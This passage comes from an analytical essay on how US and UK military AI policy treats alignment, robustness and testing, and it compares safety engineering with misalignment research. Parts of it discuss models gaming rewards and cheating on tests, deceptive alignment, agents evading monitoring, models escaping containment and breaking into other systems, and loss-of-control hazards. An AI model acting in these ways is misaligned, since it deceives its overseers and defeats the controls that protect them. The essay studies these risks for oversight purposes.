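Directive 3000.09, which defines failure to include enemy action as well as ordinary faults, also contains the main testing rules for autonomous weapons. It requires these weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and since 2012 it has explicitly required testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. The 2012 text attributed this behaviour to the effects of complex operating environments, which is close to the meaning in Scharre's later papers. A tester who followed that wording would examine a system's surroundings but would have no particular reason to examine the reward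 it received in training.

Advisers to the department have described specification problems in older terms. The National Academies warned in 2025 that requirements written in ordinary language are often imprecise, so software can meet them and still not perform as anticipated. They suggested more formal specifications, which many practitioners find hard to write, and repeated revision of the requirements as the software takes shape. The warning fairly describes the gap between ideal and design specifications, but it concerns people who ask an AI tool to write software. For trained components inside larger systems, the same chapter focuses on unfamiliar inputs, inputs designed by an adversary, and false statements by language models.

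Rules also need people to apply them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. Drawing on a GAO review, Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing later partly recovered. GAO also looked at the office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that this office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

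### Alignment in the department's dictionary

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which led the department's work on AI, published an online lexicon several pages long, with many of its terms drawn from 2023. Robustness is well represented. The lexicon defines robust AI as "resilient to significant changes to input data" and able to repel adversarial attacks, so a single entry covers both natural changes, such as snow, and deliberate ones, such as painted roofs. The entry on distributional robustness is muddled. It is mostly about treating rare classes fairly, and it describes models as handling "out-of-distribution cases seen during training", although a case in the training data is not outside the training distribution.

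The lexicon uses "emergent" in the machine-learning sense, defining emergent capabilities as unexpected output, good, bad or neutral, from generative models on tasks they were not specifically trained for. Directive 3000.09 uses the word for surprises that arise in a complex environment, so a test engineer who read both texts could reasonably conclude that they were unrelated.

The lexicon has an entry for "reward function" but none for specification gaming, reward hacking, misalignment or assurance. The closest entry is "alignment", defined as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values". The office took this definition from a list of keywords for BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models that Google researchers started, and restricted the term to generative AI. A related entry, "alignment problem", describes responses that do not match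 people's "moral or aesthetic preferences". Both entries are grouped with toxicity and privacy under ethics and governance.

These definitions do not specify whose preferences count. That is the most important detail for a weapon or a staff tool, because the public, the developer, the commander and the enemy all have preferences. On the natural reading, the ranking tool that lists ten supply trucks raises no alignment question, since it need not be a generative model and nobody would find a truck morally offensive. One could stretch the definition to count the commander's wish for command posts as a human preference, but an official looking for ethical problems would probably not consider it. Another entry uses "the alignment problem" in a much narrower sense, when it describes adding keywords to a prompt to bring the answer closer to the desired format.

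*Off Target*, a CNAS paper, gives the definition in a footnote but uses "alignment" in the narrower sense of pursuing intended objectives. It explains why a definition based on general human values suits armed forces badly. Companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require withholding information from users who lack clearance, deceiving an enemy, and using force.

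### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the department, which had by then adopted Department of War as a second name. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but does not define alignment.

Under the lexicon's definition of alignment, the sentence means officials should tolerate models whose values or manners are somewhat off, while under CNAS's definition it means they should tolerate systems that pursue the wrong objective. The strategy's passage on responsible AI favours the first reading, because it addresses "ideological 'tuning'" that might stop a model from giving objectively truthful answers. But the second reading matters a great deal for Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading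 projects, which is meant to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The argument for speed has some force. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* describes the aim as extending an American lead, and a lead in targeting or air defence can save lives. Much of the department's planned AI use is also ordinary office work, in which a misaligned model might waste a few hours. But the sentence applies the same judgement to every use. Accepting imperfect alignment in a program that drafts travel orders is little reason to accept it in one that proposes targets.

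The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when they get in the way of rapid fielding, and it sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It tells officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war". Horowitz and Scharre thought the temptation to cut testing short was strongest in wartime.

The department's users are to get new models within 30 days of public release, and the test record starts again with each new model. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. That is feasible for questions a computer can mark, but much harder for answers that an experienced officer has to judge.

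Hegseth's choice of measures creates its own specification problem. The strategy would fund systems mainly according to metrics of AI usage and mission impact, and it threatens the budgets of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Usage resembles the clicks in the advertising example. Staff may use a tool because it is good, or because their commander's funding depends on it. Mission impact is a better measure but harder to count, and the strategy does not explain how to count it.

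### Anthropic and the department

The strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, by early July, and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic, whose models the department was already using, would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

In a statement published on 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the first-named author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. *Concrete Problems* had separated failures caused by wrong objectives from those caused by poor learning, but his argument to the Pentagon was about reliability. He may have thought this the strongest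 argument for a military audience, or the right description of the models' faults. Either way, it suggests that the obstacle would shrink as the technology improved.

The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told CNBC in March that Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain because Anthropic had built its own policy preferences into the model. The department's objection had little to do with reliability. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February.

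CNAS traces the confrontation partly to different views of how to handle reliability and alignment. The two sides were also relying on different people's intentions. If a model declines a lawful order because its developer trained it to, it is working properly under CSET's 2021 definition of specification, which refers to the designer's intentions, but not under DeepMind's, which refers to the operator's. In this dispute, the designer was a company and the operator was a government customer. Michael's complaint fits the lexicon, which defines alignment in terms of values. A department that uses that definition will naturally ask whose values a company has put into its model.

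By late summer, Anthropic does not seem to have regained the standing it had with the department before the dispute. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the department added xAI's and OpenAI's models to Google's on GenAI.mil, the portal for its general staff. Claude was not one of the three. One portal is weak evidence about the rest of the department, and it does not settle the legal question.

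### What Congress asked for

Congress had taken a different approach a few weeks before the strategy, in the annual defence authorization act enacted on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the secretary to create a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built a model, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, whereas the sentence about imperfect alignment did not distinguish uses by risk.

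The secretary must then assess every "major" AI system. A system is major if it is connected to an important information system, supports military operations or the department's other functions, and has at least 500 users a year. A word processor's AI assistant would easily qualify, but a targeting aid that 40 analysts use would not, regardless of how many strikes they based on it. The team could still choose to cover the aid in its general guidelines.

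*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) concerns systems more advanced than any that exist now, including ones that approach artificial general intelligence. It creates a steering committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must consider how people could override such systems and how commanders would keep oversight of them. Both fall under what DeepMind calls assurance, though the section doesn't use the word. The committee must report by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

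A separate provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, covers the intelligence agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven. It requires secure places to test AI models before purchase and standards for testing them in proportion to risk. It also extends existing policies to public models that agencies run on classified networks, but it sets no deadline. Its examples of common uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, the tasks in which distributional shift does most damage. None of the examples is an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, where specification gaming would be the greater worry.

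The three sections do not mention robustness, misalignment or a wrong objective, though "performance" and "safety" are broad enough terms to let officials test for all of these. Congress was more specific about attackers. Section 1512 requires a security policy that addresses data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

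### Progress by December 2026

Some of the deadlines have passed and others have not.

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Steering committee in place (section 1535) | 1 April 2026 |
| Assessment team in place (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 |
| Lead organisations chosen for each type of AI application (section 1533) | 1 January 2027 |
| Steering committee's report (section 1535) | 31 January 2027 |
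| Assessment framework finished (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 |
| Major systems assessed (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 |

Public reporting does not show whether the department met the two spring deadlines. The framework is not due for another six months, so the strategy's 30-day target for new models has been in effect without it.

The office that leads the assessment team has meanwhile changed its name. The department says the office's mission and existing programmes will stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The change follows a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

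The House Armed Services Committee has published proposals for fiscal 2027 that include an AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The reporting programme resembles the shared record of accidents that Arnold and Toner proposed in 2021, and its title covers both accidents and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A pending Senate intelligence bill has sections on improving AI policies and standards and on reviewing how agencies use AI to support targeting.

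### Britain's dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Engineers use "dependability" to cover reliability, safety, security and related qualities, so the title places the subject within their discipline. The directive puts into practice five principles the ministry published in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

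The British reliability principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, so it names robustness, which the American principles of 2020 leave implicit. It defines reliability as meeting intended design and deployment criteria and performing as expected. A robot that covers its camera may meet its design criteria exactly, and whether it performs as expected depends on whose expectations are used. Directive 3000.09's phrase about functioning as intended or designed is ambiguous in the same way.

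The British principle on harm is slightly broader than the American text on equity, which deals with unintended bias. The British principle also covers unintended harms, and it applies to systems that learn, change or move to a new use after their introduction. This comes close to goal misgeneralization, but the principles still describe the harm without the mechanism, so a British test team would have to get the idea of a flawed reward from another source.

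### The texts side by side

The table records whether each text contains a category by name, in other words, or not at all.

| Text | Robustness | Specification | Assurance | Emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020) | In other words, by limiting systems to defined uses | In other words, as intended functions and unintended behaviour | By name, with testing | In other words, as unintended consequences |
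| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | By name | Unclear, since failure means not working "as intended or designed" | In other words, through testing and operators' controls | By name, as a subject for testing |
| US lexicon | By name | Only as alignment with preferences or values | No entry of its own, but part of the definition of "reliable" | By name, as unexpected abilities |
| US strategy (January 2026) | Only in passing, as praise for new models | As "alignment", without a definition | Absent | Absent |
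| Sections 1533, 1535 and 6603 (2025) | In other words, as performance and safety | Absent | In other words, as testing, documentation and human override | Absent |
| UK principles behind JSP 936 | By name | In other words, as intended criteria and unintended harms | In other words, as understanding and human control | In other words, as harm from systems that learn or change |

Some of these entries depend on judgement, especially where a broad phrase such as "unintended consequences" could cover almost anything. The texts also apply to different systems. Directive 3000.09 has the most detailed testing rules of the American texts, but it covers weapon systems, so the ranking tool's developers would probably have to follow mainly the 2020 principles and whatever the assessment team writes by June 2027.

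## Whether established safety engineering is enough

The team that must write the Pentagon's assessment framework by June 2027 could start from research on specification and misalignment, or from the methods engineers already use for aircraft, reactors and missiles. CNAS argues that misalignment differs enough from unreliability to need separate treatment. Several other writers think older disciplines already cover most of the problems, and some think the new vocabulary is making military systems less safe.

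### Accidents that began with a contract

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) looks for the causes of military software accidents in the years before anyone uses the software. He thinks two existing theories of accidents start too late, because they concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. Perrow's theory holds that some accidents are inevitable, while a rival school, which studies "high reliability organizations" such as aircraft-carrier crews, holds that experience and a habit of learning from mistakes can prevent accidents. Under the usual "waterfall" method of buying software, officials fix the requirements, contractors build to them, and soldiers first try the result near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design.

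He deliberately chose three accidents that scholars often explain by the older theories. He traced each one through declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with people who had built and tested the systems. The strongest evidence for his explanation would be a known fault that better training could not have fixed and that persisted because of how the software was developed.

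Ding partly blames the design of the AEGIS display for the *Vincennes* crew's mistake about whether the Iranian airliner was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, crews had to compare readings taken at different times during combat to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. By Jaffe's account, the Navy discussed the software requirements in only one meeting, which lasted a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

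Tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, the error that later killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Its crew was confused about which station controlled which propeller, on a touch-screen system that the Navy had modernised without consulting its own human-factors experts.

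Ding contrasts these with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force's own programmers had developed the flight-planning software in short cycles with its users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, they fixed it within 12 hours.

The evidence about the Patriot's misidentification of aircraft is persuasive because the fault was known. The Kabul evidence is weaker because it compares a scheduling tool used in one 17-day operation with weapons and a warship's controls. Ding also warns against reading too much into one mission, and he concedes that the false missile track behind the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better than his own.

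Ding expects AI to bring new risks, but he points out that armed forces will still be buying software. He also counts software as failing if it meets every technical requirement but not its users' needs, which is close to a specification problem. Officers who tried an early version of the ranking tool would probably have complained that easily confirmed trucks were crowding out command posts.

His remedy is less dependable when a system learns from its users. If developers retrain a tool every few weeks on operators' reactions, the tool may learn to please the operators, as the simulated hand pleased its raters.

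### Weapons inside an organisation

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper from the research organisation CNA, argued that the public worries about the wrong risks. He recalled that a chief executive of BP made staff put lids on their coffee cups for safety, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. He examined the fears that AI will destroy humanity, that nobody will answer for a machine's war crimes, and that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He judged the military risk to be low in each case, because the fears either assumed a general intelligence that did not exist or ignored how armed forces use weapons.

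Before a soldier decides to fire, legal review, training, rules of engagement, planning and commander's intent have already limited what can happen, so commanders can compensate for a risky weapon elsewhere in that process. Lewis's evidence comes from Afghanistan, where planners began making difficult judgements before combat instead of during it after General Stanley McChrystal made protecting civilians a priority. For example, they placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery less. Over time, international forces caused fewer civilian casualties.

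Lewis did not think military AI was safe. He listed risks that he thought armed forces were neglecting, including testing AI with procedures designed for rule-based systems. An AI system might also change after testing, so the version in use would not be the one the testers had approved.

He relied heavily on the distinction between narrow AI, which does one task and has no will of its own, and general AI, which he thought was distant if possible at all. General-purpose models have since blurred that line, and two of them broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Even in 2018, the distinction did not address specification gaming, since the boat that circled the lagoon could play only one game and had no will, yet it still exploited a flawed score.

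His point about layers of control has held up better, though it applies only if the layers do not depend on the system they are meant to check. Planners who work from the ranking tool's list, for example, will miss whatever the tool left out.

### Reliable and unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She rejects the belief that a system is safe as long as its parts do not fail, which she calls one of the most pervasive in engineering.

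Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed during its descent. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was normal. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so by the engineers' definition neither had failed.

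Leveson separates requirements, which come from a system's mission, from constraints, which limit how the system may carry it out. For the cleaning robot, a clean office is the requirement and an unbroken vase is a constraint. Amodei and colleagues would say the designer left something out of the objective.

Her method for finding hazards is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* starts from the assumption that unsafe interactions between parts can cause accidents even when every part works. An analyst begins with the losses people want to avoid, then maps who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. The table applies these steps to the ranking tool.

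| Step | Result for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | The enemy offensive succeeds because the day's strikes leave known command posts untouched |
| Control structure | Developers control the tool through its score, the tool influences the commander through its list, and developers see only the confirmation rate |
| Unsafe control action | The tool leaves a known command post off the list |
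| Loss scenario | Command posts are hard to confirm within a day, so training pushes them down the list, and developers read the rising confirmation rate as progress |

The analysis can find the flaw even if no part of the tool breaks. An engineer could turn the result into a constraint, such as requiring the list to include every command post that intelligence has located.

On this view, security analysts turned to machine-learning researchers for something their own engineers could have supplied. Thomas (2012) wrote in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that older techniques overlooked flawed requirements and that Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed to catch them. The dates support this view, since Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, published the report four years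 before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Analysts also chose an accident theory that Leveson disputes. Scharre built on Perrow's work. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices. Redundancy adds complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify a design.

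But if Leveson is right that most engineers confused safety with reliability, analysts who consulted them might have learned about reliability instead. Arnold and Toner did much the same when they explained robustness using the experience of nuclear and chemical plants. Machine-learning researchers also pointed out that training selects for whatever raises a score, which the Mars Polar Lander does not illustrate. The lander's flaw did harm when ordinary noise happened to trigger it.

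### The charge against the laboratories

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes further and argues that the AI laboratories' vocabulary does harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse the laboratories of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones to speed up military use.

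Their central objection comes from Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which classes alignment as a system requirement because it concerns whether a system does what somebody wants. Safety is about harm to people and their surroundings, including harm from a system that does exactly what its owner wants. For example, a target-ranking tool that perfectly reflected its commander's priorities could still recommend striking a command post in the basement of a school. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that many AI safety methods confuse safety with better functionality and push responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

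Khlaaf and West also object to laboratories deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis during the Cold War, held that experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers use a documented safety argument to show that a system meets a limit already set. Khlaaf and West think that laboratories have reversed this order by using such arguments to set their own targets, and that promises such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe" don't specify a numerical limit.

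The safety integrity level, an established scale, has four grades. The lowest allows a safety function to fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and the highest allows no more than one in 10,000. The lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models was 0.8 per cent. A safety function that failed that often would reach the second-lowest grade. Cheating on an ordinary task is not the same as a safety function failing, but the comparison gives an idea of how far these rates are from what engineers require for the most dangerous systems.

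Their evidence that the vocabulary has done harm is mixed. They cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to create a way of evaluating generative AI. It tested general capabilities instead of fitness for particular military uses, and led to a new unit for rapid experimentation. They also quote a 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and then praised reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. The speech suggests that people now hear the word "safety" differently, but it is harder to show that the laboratories' definitions caused the change.

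The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon complicates the accusation, because Anthropic was the side urging caution. Khlaaf and West could reply that the industry helped spread the idea of an arms race, and they cite an article co-written by Anthropic's chief executive among those promoting it. Their description of concerns about capabilities as "speculative" is harder to defend since the break-in at Hugging Face.

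Safety engineers can criticise how laboratories handle misalignment without rejecting the idea itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the laboratories' approach to safety cases from the standpoint of traditional assurance, but its worked example treats deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers', as a hazardous event. A traditional safety argument can therefore cover a misaligned system, as long as somebody understands misalignment well enough to describe it.

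### Listing the hazards of a general-purpose model

Both sides accept that models can do harm while working as designed. They differ over whether engineers can list the possible harms of a system that will attempt almost any task.

Khlaaf thinks engineers cannot do this for a model in general and should assess particular uses instead. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain from driverless cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which a car is meant to work. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. An army would assess a language model separately for translating documents and for proposing targets. This is sensible for weapons, but a force with 40 uses and six new models a year would need 240 assessments annually.

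Even a narrow use may not stay fixed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a supplier may update a model outside the user's control, and that new abilities that no requirement mentions can appear with scale or further training. Traditional approval assumes that a system stays the same until its owner changes the design.

Leveson's school replies that engineers do not need to foresee every cause. Dulac and colleagues note that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. An engineer could similarly require a way to cut off an AI agent's network access without knowing why the agent might misuse it.

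Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tested this reply on a difficult case, a coding agent inside a company that develops frontier models. They used STPA and two related methods, and reconstructed a typical company from public documents. The analysis identified eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the abilities of the deployed model. The methods needed little adaptation, and they found problems that tests of a model alone would miss:

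- An order to stop an agent could come too late to prevent harm, either because monitoring takes time or because the company's procedures are slow.
- Published policies name someone who can widen an agent's use before an audit, but no equivalent person who can narrow it.
- A new model can replace an old one overnight, while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
- As an agent adds more code and tests to a company's software, its mistakes become part of the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.

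The last two apply directly to an armed force that receives new models within 30 days of release. But Carlucci and colleagues had no inside information, so they could not confirm that any real company has these problems. Other analysts using the same methods might also produce a different list.

Their exercise supports Leveson's school on the narrow question of whether engineers can list hazards. Anyone who runs a model in a closed environment has already thought of escape as a hazard, as OpenAI had before its models escaped in July. Building a barrier that holds is harder, and requires some idea of how a model might get past it.

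Listing hazards also does not show how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues explain that analysts usually break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each, but that loss of control has no agreed set of steps and no past catastrophes to count. Methods for measuring a model's tendency to misbehave are also immature. Khlaaf and West's demand for numerical limits is therefore much easier to meet for the errors of a targeting aid, which testers can run thousands of times, than for the chance that a general model escapes control.

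### When the system looks for gaps

A system that searches for its own solutions poses a more serious challenge to the older methods. One method that Carlucci and colleagues used examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. It assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption.

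Engineers have some answers. Computer security has always dealt with opponents who look for weaknesses, and Thomas (2019) presents both safety and security as problems of control. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers accept they cannot understand a machine-learning component well enough to trust it, and surround it with simpler systems that they can understand and trust. For the patrol drone that learned to fly straight at foreign aircraft, a conventional program could block any course that came within five kilometres of one, even if nobody understood why the drone had chosen that course.

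Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that such guards have limits. A guard that enforces a distance limit needs only a radar measurement, but one that stopped strikes on school buses would have to recognise a school bus, which probably requires another learned system. They therefore suggest combining different kinds of system and limiting how much anyone trusts each one.

Training can also move the problem elsewhere. If developers put the five-kilometre limit into the simulator and continue to reward the drone for making aircraft turn back, it might learn to aim its targeting radar at them from just outside the limit. A foreign pilot could take this as preparation for an attack, even though the guard had worked as designed. An engineer using Leveson's method could add a constraint on the radar, but would first have to anticipate this behaviour.

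Specialists in learning systems can help by training many versions of the drone in simulation, seeing which loopholes those versions find, and giving the results to the safety engineers as loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues have already used a language model to draft such scenarios, although they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

Some hazards would be difficult to find by reasoning about the system. Anthropic discovered by experiment that learning to cheat on tests could lead a model to sabotage elsewhere, which nothing in the control structure of a coding tool would suggest. Once researchers had reported the link, an engineer could include the training process in the hazard analysis and add a constraint on how developers reward the model.

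The case for separate expertise is therefore strongest where engineers need to know what training produces, and weaker where they need to decide which outcomes are unacceptable or who can stop a system. CNAS is right that testing and repair alone will not deal with misalignment, but Leveson had already said the same about safety in general. If the Pentagon's assessment team hires only machine-learning specialists, it may measure accurately how often a model cheats without anyone asking what the cheating could do in a particular command post. A team of only safety engineers would probably ask that, but might not think of the targeting radar.
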